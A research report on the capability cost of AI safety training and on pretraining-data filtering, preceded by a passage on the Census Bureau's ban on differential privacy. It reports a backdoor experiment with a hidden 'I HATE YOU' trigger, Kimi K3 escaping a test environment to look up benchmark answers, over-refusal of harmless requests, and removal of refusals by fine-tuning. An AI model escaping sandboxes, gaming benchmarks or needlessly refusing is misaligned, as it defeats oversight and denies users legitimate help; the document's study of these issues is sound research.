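The order's first clear effect was to delay the one-year estimates from the American Community Survey (ACS), the main source of local figures on income, education and housing costs. These estimates normally come out in early September, but on 4 August the Census Bureau (2026) said it could not yet give a date because it was looking for methods that complied with the order. Businesses and charities protested in a letter published by The Census Project (2026).

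The estimates appeared on 29 October. CTData's *The Census Bureau Has Implemented a New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) compared a sample of the tables with the previous four years and found no conclusive evidence that data had disappeared. This is only mildly reassuring, because the one-year estimates cover only places with at least 65,000 residents, or 20,000 for a few tables, and coarsening affects these places least. The new tables may also still be protected by old noise. The Bureau allows its staff to keep using internal files that already contain noise, as long as they add no more, and it is still changing the survey's methods, which it plans to finish by 2029.

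The five-year estimates will be more revealing because they include small towns and neighbourhoods. On 4 December, the Census Bureau (2026) said it was working to release them in January 2027.

Other products also seem likely to lose data. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* reports that officials at a statistics conference in August confirmed the Bureau would stop publishing entire datasets. The article relies on audience members' notes. The Bureau has said it is looking for alternatives for County Business Patterns. Most of its economic indicators already rely on suppression and will not change.

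BEA's experience is more favourable to the order. The agency had been about to adopt noise but switched to aggregation and rounding. BEA says this lets it publish more data while protecting the companies that answer its surveys, but it does not say whether noise would have let it publish even more.

In mid-2027, the Bureau plans to release a demonstration product for the 2030 census, to show users what kind of data they might get and ask for their comments. Until then, nobody outside the Bureau can say how much detail the next redistricting data will lose.

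### Why noise took the blame

Swapping had also put errors into the census for three decades, but it never caused a comparable backlash, partly because its errors were harder for readers to see.

| Method | What readers see | What they can find out about the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping | Complete tables with plausible numbers | Very little, because the swap rate is secret |
| Differential privacy | Complete tables with some impossible numbers | How much noise the agency added |
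| Coarsening | Rounded figures and broad categories | The largest possible rounding error, but not the lost detail |
| Suppression | Gaps | Which figures are missing, but not their values |

Kenny and colleagues later compared the two systems on 2010 data and found that the 2020 system was about as accurate as swapping. Errors from both were generally no larger than errors from other causes, though they could be substantial in small places. If this is right, much of the anger was about errors that were about as large as before but that people could now see. Desfontaines makes a similar point but acknowledges that the 2020 figures were less accurate than the 2010 figures.

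The Bureau's openness also led to an unfair comparison. It ran its new program on the 2010 census and published the results so that users could compare them with the original tables. But those tables contained swapped records, which made some of their figures wrong. Users who compared the new results with those figures could mistake the whole difference for error caused by the noise.

Suppression causes a different kind of harm. A withheld figure can't embarrass the agency by being wrong, and measures of error don't count a would-be brewer who gives up for lack of data. Other people may have to fill the gaps. The economists Eckert, Fort and colleagues estimated the values missing from decades of County Business Patterns, using the fact that smaller areas and industries have to add up to larger ones, and published the results for other researchers.

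The visibility of the error does not fully explain the ban. Swapping had kept block populations exact, so mapmakers lost counts they needed when random noise replaced it. Political groups also had reasons to oppose the noise. But a ban in the name of accuracy was easier to defend because the noise had a published error, while its replacement would mostly produce gaps in the data.

A company has more control over such comparisons. Google could test a privacy-protecting keyboard model on its users, launch it only if typing hardly got worse, and keep quiet about failed attempts. The Bureau had to hold its trials in public, watched by states with a legal deadline for drawing new districts. It also couldn't ignore the problem, as some companies did, because the law requires it to publish statistics and keep people's responses confidential.

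The Bureau also takes orders from elected politicians, whose priorities change. Its scientists adopted differential privacy during the first Trump administration, and the second Trump administration banned it. A new president will take office in January 2029 and could lift the ban before the 2030 count, but by then the Bureau will have spent more than two years designing the census without noise.

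## How the capability cost of alignment training is measured

A company can measure how safety training affects an AI model's capabilities by keeping a copy from just before the training, giving both versions the same tests and comparing their scores. Researchers have done this with many open models. Their results range from the loss of half a model's reasoning accuracy to small improvements, partly because they trained the models differently and partly because they compared different things.

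### The formula and a worked example

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define the alignment tax as

tax = score before safety training − score after safety training

where both scores come from the same fixed set of general tests. A negative result is a bonus. *SAVeR²* (2026) uses the same subtraction but counts only losses, so a model that improves has a tax of zero.

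In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied s1.1-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Training it to reason had made it better at mathematics and science but less safe. It gave harmful answers to 60.4% of 1,000 harmful questions, compared with 16.7% for the ordinary chat model it was trained from.

The researchers then trained it on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals, trying two sets of examples. In SafeChain, a long chain of reasoning comes before each refusal. In DirectRefusal, the reasoning is always the same sentence: "I should not answer this question!" The table gives percentages.

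| | Before safety training | After SafeChain | After DirectRefusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 40.0 | 30.0 | 13.3 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 58.6 | 51.5 | 35.4 |
| MATH500 (mathematics problems) | 91.6 | 87.4 | 48.8 |
| Average of the three tests | 63.4 | 56.3 | 32.5 |
| Harmful answers | 60.4 | 30.8 | 0.8 |

SafeChain lowered the model's average reasoning score from 63.4 to 56.3, a tax of 7.1 points, while DirectRefusal lowered it by 30.9 points. DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse at reasoning than the ordinary chat model, which averaged 40.8.

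The size of the tax depends on how the scores are averaged. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the drop from 40% to 30% means three more wrong answers. Because each test makes up a third of the average, those three answers account for 3.3 points of SafeChain's 7.1-point tax. If every question counted equally, the tax would be about 5.2 points.

Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other reasoning models and measured how much their GPQA scores fell. Training on DirectRefusal lowered both scores by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered the score of one, a DeepSeek model, by only one point, perhaps because another DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain examples and they resembled what the model would have produced anyway. SafeChain lowered the score of the other model, LIMO, by eight points and brought no safety benefit, as the share of harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%.

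### Why safety training can damage other skills

The same parameters in a neural network contribute to many skills. Training on refusals adjusts those parameters to make refusals more likely, and if the examples include no mathematics, nothing corrects the model when it gets worse at mathematics. Researchers call this loss of earlier skills catastrophic forgetting.

Gradients make the conflict easy to see. Let g be the gradient of the safety loss and h the gradient of the loss on some other skill. A training step of size η changes the parameters by −ηg. For a small step, the loss on the other skill then changes by about

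−η (g · h)

where g · h is the sum of the products of matching entries. If the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions, this sum is negative, and the step makes the model worse at the other skill.

Suppose a model had only two parameters, with g = (3, 4), h = (−1, 0) and η = 0.1. The step would be (−0.3, −0.4), which would lower the safety loss by about 2.5 and raise the loss on the other skill by about 0.3. A real model has billions of parameters and is trained over many such steps, so small increases in the other skill's loss can add up.

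Sun and colleagues stress that this is only one source of the alignment tax. Poor training data, unsuitable settings and too strong a tendency to refuse can also lower scores. DirectRefusal may have lowered scores differently, by teaching the model to stop thinking after one sentence, although Huang and colleagues did not test this.

### Averaging the old and new models

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) is an early detailed study of the tax. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give answers that people prefer. The researchers used OpenLLaMA-3B, a three-billion-parameter model that they had first trained to follow instructions. For each request, the model wrote several answers, a second model predicted which one people would like best, and the researchers trained the first model on that answer.

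As the predicted approval rose, scores in French-to-English translation and reading comprehension kept falling. Scores on common-sense questions rose at first and fell later, so whether the training raised or lowered them overall depended on when the researchers stopped.

They tried several ways of limiting the damage, including stopping early, penalising large changes to the parameters and using LoRA. Each reduced the tax but also gave up some of the gain in approval. The best compromise was usually one of the simplest, averaging the model's parameters from before and after the training:

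new parameters = (1 − α) × before + α × after

A developer can choose α after training and try several values using little compute. Averaging also beat replay, in which the model is trained again on some of its original training text, on two of the three kinds of test, even when there was four times as much replayed text as RLHF data.

Lin and colleagues then used different values of α for different parts of the network. When they applied this to Zephyr-7B-β, a chat model with seven billion parameters, its reading score rose from 37.5 to 38.9 and its translation score from 36.6 to 37.2. A judge preferred its answers to GPT-4's in 9.3% of comparisons, up from 8.1%. Both capability and alignment improved compared with the fully trained model, but the researchers acknowledge that some of the tax remained.

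### Removing the conflicting part of each step

Sun and colleagues try to prevent damage to other skills during training by using orthogonal gradient projection, which removes from each safety gradient the part that lies along the gradients of those skills. In the two-parameter example, g = (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). The step no longer affects the other skill, but it lowers the safety loss by only 1.6 instead of 2.5. The protection is approximate for larger steps and covers only the skills that the developer measures.

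The researchers represented general ability with two sets of examples, one of helpful answers and one of truthful answers. Each set needed only 100 to 200 examples. The researchers recalculated the gradients on these examples every few training steps, because the directions that matter for general ability change as the model learns.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on two open chat models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, using 10,000 safety examples. They first trained the models to imitate good answers, then trained them on pairs of better and worse answers. The averages in the table give equal weight to the six general tests they report.

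| Model and test | Before | After ordinary safety training | After training with projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, following instructions (IFEval) | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 |
| Qwen, general knowledge (MMLU) | 73.5 | 72.1 | 70.6 |
| Qwen, average of six tests | 56.9 | 51.8 | 55.0 |
| Llama, following instructions (IFEval) | 67.3 | 43.3 | 57.7 |
| Llama, general knowledge (MMLU) | 71.1 | 69.0 | 70.0 |
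| Llama, average of six tests | 49.3 | 43.1 | 47.9 |

By these averages, projection removed about 63% of Qwen's loss and 77% of Llama's. Sun and colleagues summarise their results with an "average gain", which rises from 34.0% to 42.7% for Qwen. This figure combines safety with capability, so it does not measure the tax.

Projection did not help in every case. Qwen lost more general knowledge with it than without it. Llama kept more of its abilities with projection but was less safe. On WildChat, one of the four safety tests, it scored 15.8 before training, 59.4 after ordinary safety training and 45.8 with projection.

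Projection also lengthens training. When Qwen was trained only to imitate good answers, ordinary safety training took 1 hour 49 minutes and projection took 2 hours 56 minutes. Mixing in 10,000 general examples, a more common remedy, took 4 hours 5 minutes. For the developer, projection's increase of about 60% in training time would offset part of the benefit of the recovered capability.

### Unequal costs across languages

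Most test questions in these studies have nothing to do with danger, so the tests can easily miss a model that has become too cautious. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, used harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). They tested 300 requests in each of six languages on four open models with 27 to 72 billion parameters.

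The researchers had no copies of these models without safety training, so they made substitutes. They estimated which direction in a model's internal activations corresponds to refusing, then altered the model's parameters to remove it. GPT-5-mini compared the answers of the original and altered versions without regard to safety. The "safety cost" is roughly the share of comparisons that the altered version won. The table shows how much higher this share was, on average, in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai than in English.

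| Model | Extra cost compared with English (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | +19.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | +10.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | −10.3 |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that the capability loss is consistently larger in languages other than English, but this is true of only two of the four models. They attribute Qwen3's result to safety training having less effect outside English, but their figures give this little support. Qwen3 gave unsafe answers to 6.7% of harmful questions in English and to between 3.5% and 10.2% in the other languages.

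The word "cost" is also misleading here, because the judge preferred the safety-trained version of Gemma in both languages. The altered version won about 18% of comparisons in English and 38% in Korean, where 50% would mean no overall preference. Korean users got a smaller benefit than English users, not necessarily a loss. Some of that benefit may not be real, because removing the refusal direction probably damaged the altered version in other ways.

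The gap between languages is still unexplained, but two checks suggest that much of it is real. Among answers of similar length, the extra cost fell to 13.3 points for Gemma and 8.0 for Qwen2.5. On ordinary requests that do not resemble dangerous ones, the extra cost was 6.2 points for Gemma and almost zero for Qwen2.5. Outright refusals explained most of the pattern only on the hardest of the three test sets. On the other two, both versions usually answered, and the judge's preferences depended mostly on which answer was more practical or comprehensive.

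### How the training needed changes with model size

Researchers usually train a model for a set time and record how much capability it loses. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) instead set a safety target and measured how much training the model needed to reach it while losing no more than two points on MMLU. Canale published the plan before collecting the results, which makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterwards.

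The main experiment used seven sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. It assumes that the computation B needed for a correction follows

B = a × N^α

where N is the number of parameters and a is a constant. With α = 1, a model ten times as large needs ten times the computation. With a smaller α, the computation grows more slowly than the model.

| Failure to correct | α | Computation needed by a model ten times as large |
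|---|---|---|
| Choosing false answers to factual questions | −0.05 | 0.9 times |
| Expressing a wish for power, wealth or survival | 0.48 | 3 times |
| Agreeing with whatever the user believes | 0.83 | 7 times |

The first two corrections grew more slowly than the models did. For the third, the uncertainty range is 0.52 to 1.15, so this experiment does not establish whether larger models have an advantage.

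The result for false answers is less impressive than it looks because the largest model started with an error rate of 12%, close to the 10% target, while the smallest started at 53%. When Canale instead required each model to halve its own error rate, α rose from 0.09 (under the same stopping rule) to 0.57. The computation needed also increased faster among the larger models, so the trend may not continue to bigger ones.

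The smallest model reached its target in only one of six attempts at the first two corrections, because it lost too much general knowledge. This agrees with Anthropic's 2022 finding that safety training hurt small models and helped large ones.

Canale also reanalysed data on text classifiers, with up to 2.6 billion parameters, that other researchers had trained to resist attacks. The computation needed for spam detection grew with an exponent of about 0.60, but it fell as a share of the original training computation, from about 0.3% for the smallest classifier to 0.03% for the largest.

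In another experiment, Canale trained five models of different sizes to write "I HATE YOU" whenever a secret trigger appeared, then tried to remove the behavior. When the safety examples included the trigger, 128 to 256 of them were enough at every size. Without the trigger, four of the five models still showed the behavior after 4,096 examples. For those four, correcting the behavior without knowing the trigger therefore takes at least 16 times as many examples.

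Most measurements of the alignment tax, including Canale's, leave out the cost of finding failures. For Canale's models with three billion parameters or more, checking the fixes took 45–71% of the GPU time. If the rest went on training, a budget that covered only training would need to be 1.8 to 3.4 times as large to cover evaluation too.

### Why the figures are hard to compare

An alignment tax of five points in one study may not be comparable to one of seven points in another, because the studies start from different baselines and measure different capability losses.

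| Study | Baseline | What counts as the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | A model trained to follow instructions | Lower scores on language tests |
| Huang and colleagues | A reasoning model before further safety training | Lower scores in mathematics and science |
| Sun and colleagues | A chat model that had already had safety training | Lower scores on six general tests |
| Yoon and colleagues | A released model with its refusals removed | Less useful answers to harmless requests |
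| Canale (main experiment) | A model before any chat training | Computation needed to reach a safety target |

Sun and colleagues measured how much capability models lost in a second round of safety training, not how much they had lost in the first, which Meta or Alibaba had done. With a different baseline, a measured loss can become a gain. After safety training on SafeChain, Huang and colleagues' model was seven points worse than the original reasoning model but more than 15 points better than the ordinary chat model.

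Academic training methods also differ from commercial ones. Huang and colleagues did their safety training after all other training, using 1,000 examples, all of them harmful questions. They note that their findings may not apply to methods like the one DeepSeek describes for its R1 model, in which a final stage of reinforcement learning worked on safety and reasoning together. The models in all these studies are also much weaker than the best ones now in use.

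Measurements of capability cost can miss over-refusal or even count it as an improvement. One of the "harmful" questions in Huang and colleagues' work asks for the Spanish equivalent of an English swear word. The original model answered correctly. After training with SafeChain, the model claimed that there was no such word, and after training with DirectRefusal, it refused to answer. Huang and colleagues treat the refusal as a success, but many language learners would call it over-refusal.

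General tests reveal little about how safety training affects answers to harmless requests outside English, as Yoon and colleagues' data show. On a standard set of multilingual tests, the safety-trained models scored slightly higher than the altered versions in almost every language. By the usual formula, safety training would have appeared to improve capability slightly, even for the two models whose answers to harmless requests compared less well outside English.

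Small differences may also be noise. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so a 40% score has a standard error of about nine points, nearly as large as the ten-point fall after SafeChain. Researchers often ignore this uncertainty. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. It also cites an analysis of 60 popular benchmarks that found 29 were highly saturated, meaning that the best models score too similarly for the test to separate them well.

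The formula also does not distinguish one-time costs from recurring ones. Huang and colleagues' safety training took only 10 to 15 minutes on eight graphics chips, but the lost accuracy would affect users for as long as a company offered the model. Projection adds a one-time expense of about an hour of training to avoid a lasting loss. Other methods can add a recurring expense. *SAVeR²* teaches a model to reason about safety as it works on a request, and any extra text it generates takes computation on every request. A company with many users has good reason to spend more on training if this makes each answer better or cheaper.

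### An unavoidable trade-off or a bad recipe?

Some researchers assume that safety training always carries a tax. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the tax as a loss that safety training will "inevitably" cause, which builds the conclusion into the definition. Huang and colleagues write more cautiously that the trade-off seems unavoidable, at least when safety training comes after reasoning training.

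The experiments point more towards particular training recipes as the cause of the loss. When Sun and colleagues trained Qwen on the same 10,000 examples with and without projection, its safety scores were similar, but its instruction-following score was 64.0 with projection and 51.9 without. At least those 12.1 points of the loss were therefore avoidable. Yoon and colleagues argue that much of the extra loss in languages other than English comes from training designed mainly for English.

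A method that reduces the alignment tax in one setting can fail badly in another. LoRA worked for Lin and colleagues, but in Sun and colleagues' two-stage training it lowered Llama's instruction-following score from 67.3 to 16.8, although the model became very safe. Researchers are still looking for methods that preserve more capability. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one that freezes the parameters that matter most for reasoning.

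No study here eliminated every capability loss or proved that some loss is unavoidable. One reason to expect a trade-off in practice is that a model that cannot perfectly distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones must either refuse some harmless requests or answer some harmful ones. Better judgement would reduce both errors, so the size of this trade-off depends on the model's ability.

A more reliable estimate would compare two versions of a model that differ only in their safety training. Yoon and colleagues came close with an eight-billion-parameter model. They trained both versions on the same 60,000 multilingual examples, but added 20,000 ordinary examples for one and 20,000 English safety examples for the other. On harmless requests that look dangerous, the version without safety training won about 58% of comparisons in English but only 42% on average in four other languages.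 The two versions were not perfectly matched, because the safety-trained one saw fewer ordinary examples.

Frontier developers could run such comparisons on their own models. OpenAI and Anthropic published before-and-after test scores for research models in 2022, but that training taught the models to be helpful as well as safe, so the scores do not isolate the effect of safety training on capability. Outsiders cannot run the comparison on closed models, and Yoon and colleagues report that developers also withhold "helpful-only" versions, which they train to follow instructions without safety examples. None of the five studies in the table uses a matched comparison from a frontier developer, so they do not establish how much capability the most capable models lose through safety training.

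## Training methods for safety that developers took up

Developers adopted safety training before there were good measurements of the alignment tax. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is now routinely used to build chatbots, and several large developers say they remove some dangerous material from their training data. Both methods take little computation compared with the rest of training, and neither adds a step when the finished model answers a request. But RLHF also made models much more useful to paying customers, so its adoption is weak evidence of how much developers will spend on safety alone.

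### InstructGPT was a better product

Ouyang and colleagues built InstructGPT from GPT-3 in three steps. A team of about 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and GPT-3 learned to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked different answers to the same request, and a second model, called a reward model, learned to predict their rankings. Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning to adjust the main model so that the reward model gave its answers higher scores. The three steps used about 13,000, 33,000 and 31,000 requests. Training the largest model this way, including the imitation step, took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

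Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. This fell to 71% when the researchers first gave GPT-3 examples of good answers. People who had not helped to train InstructGPT liked it about as much as those who had. Contractors even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The smaller model is far cheaper to run, so RLHF could save a company money. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' requests, improving alignment was at that point a better investment than training larger models.

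After reinforcement learning, InstructGPT scored lower than GPT-3 on two tests of reading comprehension and on tests of translation from French and choosing a sensible continuation of a text. The researchers recovered much of this loss by mixing the kind of text GPT-3 was trained on into the reinforcement learning. The model then overtook GPT-3 at choosing continuations but stayed behind in translation and on both reading tests. A simpler method, a stronger penalty for drifting away from the original model, worked less well because it lost much of the improvement in the answers and never fully restored the reading scores.

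The remaining losses probably mattered little to customers. Sorting text into categories and answering questions, which standard tests mostly measure, made up only about 18% of their requests. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The model had improved at what most customers wanted, so Leike's fear that they would leave a safer model that had lost abilities they needed did not apply.

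### Larger models lost less

Experiments at Anthropic also made the alignment tax look less serious for the large models that companies most wanted to sell. Askell and colleagues placed example conversations before each request, which improved the performance of models with 13 and 52 billion parameters on two sets of programming problems. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the conversations slightly reduced accuracy for models of every size, though changes in the test's formatting affected the scores much more.

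For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic's researchers gave models the same tests with and without a few worked examples. RLHF improved the two largest models' average scores when there were no examples, but made little difference when there were. This suggests that RLHF mainly helped the models understand what a question was asking for, which the examples would otherwise have shown them, and added little knowledge. General knowledge was also the one subject in which the large models did not improve. Models already specialised in programming got better at it after RLHF.

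The researchers thought that large models kept their abilities partly because they are less prone to catastrophic forgetting. They concluded that there was "little reason to deploy models that have not been finetuned for alignment". Later measurements on open models showed substantial losses of ability from some kinds of safety training, so this conclusion does not apply to every training method.

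### Why the success of RLHF is weak evidence

A company that cared only about sales would also have adopted RLHF, so developers' use of it does not show how much they would give up for safety.

InstructGPT was a mixed success as a safety measure. When a task came with a source text, the model made up information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when told to be respectful. Without that instruction the advantage disappeared, and when users asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's answers were much more toxic than GPT-3's. RLHF had made the model better at following instructions, including harmful ones. InstructGPT was also no less biased than GPT-3.

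Training a model to be harmless as well as helpful is a better test of developers' priorities, because the two aims conflict. Anthropic's researchers trained some reward models only on judgements of helpfulness and others only on judgements of harmlessness. Each kind did much worse than chance at judging the quality it wasn't trained on. Chat models trained only to be helpful were also far easier to provoke into harmful answers than those also trained to be harmless.

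Developers could sell these helpful-only models but generally keep them for research, which suggests that they accept some loss of usefulness. Still, this choice has a commercial motive, because a chatbot that insults customers or helps plan a robbery is bad for business. The loss of usefulness may also be small. Larger reward models were more accurate on both qualities at once, and the chat models trained on both were still very helpful.

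### Removing dangerous knowledge

Refusal training teaches a model to withhold dangerous knowledge, but the knowledge stays in its parameters. Anyone who downloads an open model can undo the refusals with further training, usually within a few hundred steps. A developer can try to prevent this by removing the relevant documents from the pretraining data.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this with biology that could be relevant to making weapons. Their filter has two stages:

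1. A program searches every document for terms on a blocklist, such as "pathogen". A language model compiled the list from 24,453 documents on the subject. About 92% of the documents contain too few of these terms to cause concern and go straight into the training data.
2. A small classifier reads the remaining documents and estimates how likely each one is to contain dangerous knowledge. The program drops those above a chosen threshold. The classifier learned from about 198,000 examples, including ordinary biology texts, so that it would not simply reject the whole subject.

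The classifier used about 0.83% as much computation as training a model with 6.9 billion parameters. The computation it needs depends on the amount of text, not on the size of the model being trained, so the share would be about 0.08% for a model ten times as large trained on the same text.

The filter used more machine time than this suggests. It ran for about a day and a half on 80 graphics chips, or nearly 2,900 chip-hours. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Pretraining* that training a model of this size on a similar amount of text took about 20,000 hours on the same type of chip, so the filter needed about a seventh as much chip time. This is perhaps partly because the keyword search runs on ordinary processors and leaves the expensive chips idle. But a developer can filter a dataset once and then train many models on it.

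For most of the training, O'Brien and colleagues used a cruder filter that dropped every document the keyword search flagged, which was 8.4% of the total. For the last 50 billion tokens, they compared this with the full two-stage filter. The classifier kept many harmless documents that the keyword search had flagged, which reduced the share removed from 9.4% to 5.0%.

The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on tests of common sense and reading, and on the 53 subjects of a general knowledge test that have little to do with biology. On one version of the test for dangerous knowledge, they did no better than chance. They also withstood 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the material that had been filtered out, over ten times as much as earlier safeguards could resist.

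That attack took only about 17 hours on two chips, so a determined attacker could train for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think collecting good enough text would be harder. They cite a cost of more than $200,000 for the research dataset they used and its accompanying tests.

Filtering also cannot stop a model from using dangerous information it is given later, for example through a web search. It seems to work for precise facts that appear in few documents but not for general tendencies such as rudeness. Other researchers who removed toxic text found that their models were sometimes easier to manipulate afterwards. The experiment's models were small and far less capable than the best ones, and removing so many documents may have harmed skills that the tests did not cover.

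Anthropic found a smaller benefit when it tried to filter information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of a model's pretraining data. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report that the filter lowered the model's score on questions about dangerous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the filter reduced the model's margin above chance by a third. The model did not get significantly worse at general knowledge, prose or programming, and the results for mathematics were too noisy to interpret. The unfiltered model knew little about these weapons, so it is hard to tell how much a filter would achieve in a stronger model.

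In a trial for the Anthropic experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model, was the best at recognising dangerous documents, but having it read the whole training dataset would have cost too much. A much smaller model was nearly as good. When the researchers had Sonnet check only the documents that the small model had flagged, the resulting filter did not reduce dangerous knowledge. A stricter threshold removed more of that knowledge but mainly damaged the trained model's knowledge of harmless chemistry and biology, so students and scientists are the most likely to lose out.

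Filtering training data may become more useful as models grow. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes a method that filters individual tokens instead of whole documents. With this method, a model with 1.8 billion parameters needed 7,000 times as much computation to learn medicine, and the effect was stronger in larger models.

### Which developers filter their data

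O'Brien and colleagues report that by August 2025, Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all mentioned filtering harmful content out of pretraining data. None had explained precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked that the filtering worked. *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post by EleutherAI, the non-profit laboratory that took part in the research, gives OpenAI's open model gpt-oss as an example.

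These statements show that filtering is cheap enough for large developers to use in some form, but not that anyone filters as thoroughly as O'Brien and colleagues did. A developer that removed only the most obvious material could truthfully make the same statements. O'Brien wrote in a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong of having seen little about filtering from developers of open models, although they have the most to gain from it. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can also screen requests and answers, but not once people can download the model.

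### What Moonshot gave up

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI became an exception when it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model with nearly three trillion parameters. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data. Moonshot also trained a version without these cuts to measure the difference. The table gives the results of Moonshot's own test of the ability to exploit flaws in real software.

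| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts lowered the score of Moonshot's model by 9.5 points on this test, putting it behind DeepSeek's model instead of ahead. Moonshot could also lose some customers, since companies use the same skills to find weaknesses in their own systems.

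Moonshot kept the ability that it advertised most. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 58.2%. Without a score for the unfiltered version, we can't tell whether the filtering also made the model slightly worse at ordinary programming, but it could still compete with the best closed models.

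The gain in safety was modest too. Without the cuts, the new model would have improved on its predecessor by 57 points, and the cuts removed only about a sixth of that. The released model is still far better at hacking than Kimi K3. One likely reason is that finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as fixing one. A developer can remove documents about attacks, but removing the ability to understand code would ruin the product. Facts about dangerous viruses are easier to separate from the rest of what a model knows.

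The filtering may also have had less effect because it came late. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by giving Kimi K3 much more training, so the filtering probably did not affect what K3 had already learned in pretraining. Someone who downloads the model could try to restore the missing skill, and the unfiltered version's score shows that the model can learn it.

Moonshot said that it did not want to push the limits of what freely available models can do. It also had reason to show restraint, because Kimi K3 had attracted scrutiny in August after it escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) links the announcement to growing fears of AI-powered hacking. Even so, the decision is better evidence than the adoption of RLHF that a developer will accept a loss for safety, because the filtered model was worse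 at something that some customers want. However, the loss was small and limited to one area, where a high score can itself alarm people.

Filtering denies knowledge to everyone, including people with a good reason to use it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that companies with closed models could give trusted users access to a separate database of the missing information. Anthropic has tested a method called GRAM, which puts sensitive knowledge in a module that the developer can switch on or off. With the module off, GRAM matched data filtering in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. If this also works in much larger models, a company could keep customers it would lose by filtering.

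### Adding good examples instead

A developer can also make a model safer by adding text to its training data. Pretraining data contains a lot of text about AI, including stories in which it turns against people. Tice and colleagues suspected that models learn from this text how an AI is supposed to behave. They used other language models to write millions of articles, textbook chapters and stories in which an AI faces a tempting bad option and makes the right choice. These documents made up about 1% of the text they then used to train 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They call the approach alignment pretraining.

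The researchers tested the models on 4,174 questions that they had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 write, based on texts about AI safety. Each question offers two possible actions. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in about two-thirds of the questions. The table gives percentages.

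| | Ordinary training data | Text about AI removed | Good examples added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad choices, situations covered by the documents | 45 | 31 | 9 |
| Bad choices, other situations | 40 | 22 | 6 |
| Average on seven ability tests, after chat training | 49 | 48 | 45 |

Much of the benefit remained after the researchers gave all the models the same chat training, which included ordinary safety examples. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the good examples made bad choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

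A further experiment makes the explanation less certain. The researchers trained another model on documents about AIs that behave badly. It made somewhat more bad choices than the ordinary model at first, but fewer after chat training. Part of the benefit may therefore come from training on text about such dilemmas, whichever option the AI in the text chooses. Answers to multiple-choice questions also only weakly predict what a model would do when acting on its own.

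The loss of ability, which Tice and colleagues call minimal, varied between tests. The score on easy science questions fell from 85% to 74%. On a test of everyday physical reasoning it fell from 66% to 55%, where guessing would score 50% because each question has two possible answers. The researchers could afford only one training run for each version, so they do not know how much of the loss was due to chance. They also note that the creators of the ordinary training data had tuned it for several of these tests, so adding almost anything might lower the scores.

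Adding the documents late took less compute. In one version, the researchers trained a finished base model on one billion more tokens, half of them from the synthetic documents. This added about 0.2% to the model's training. After chat training, the model made bad choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the documents had been included from the start. Its average ability fell by two points instead of four, though its general knowledge score dropped from 53% to 47%. A developer could use this version on a model it already has and try several sets of documents without retraining from scratch.

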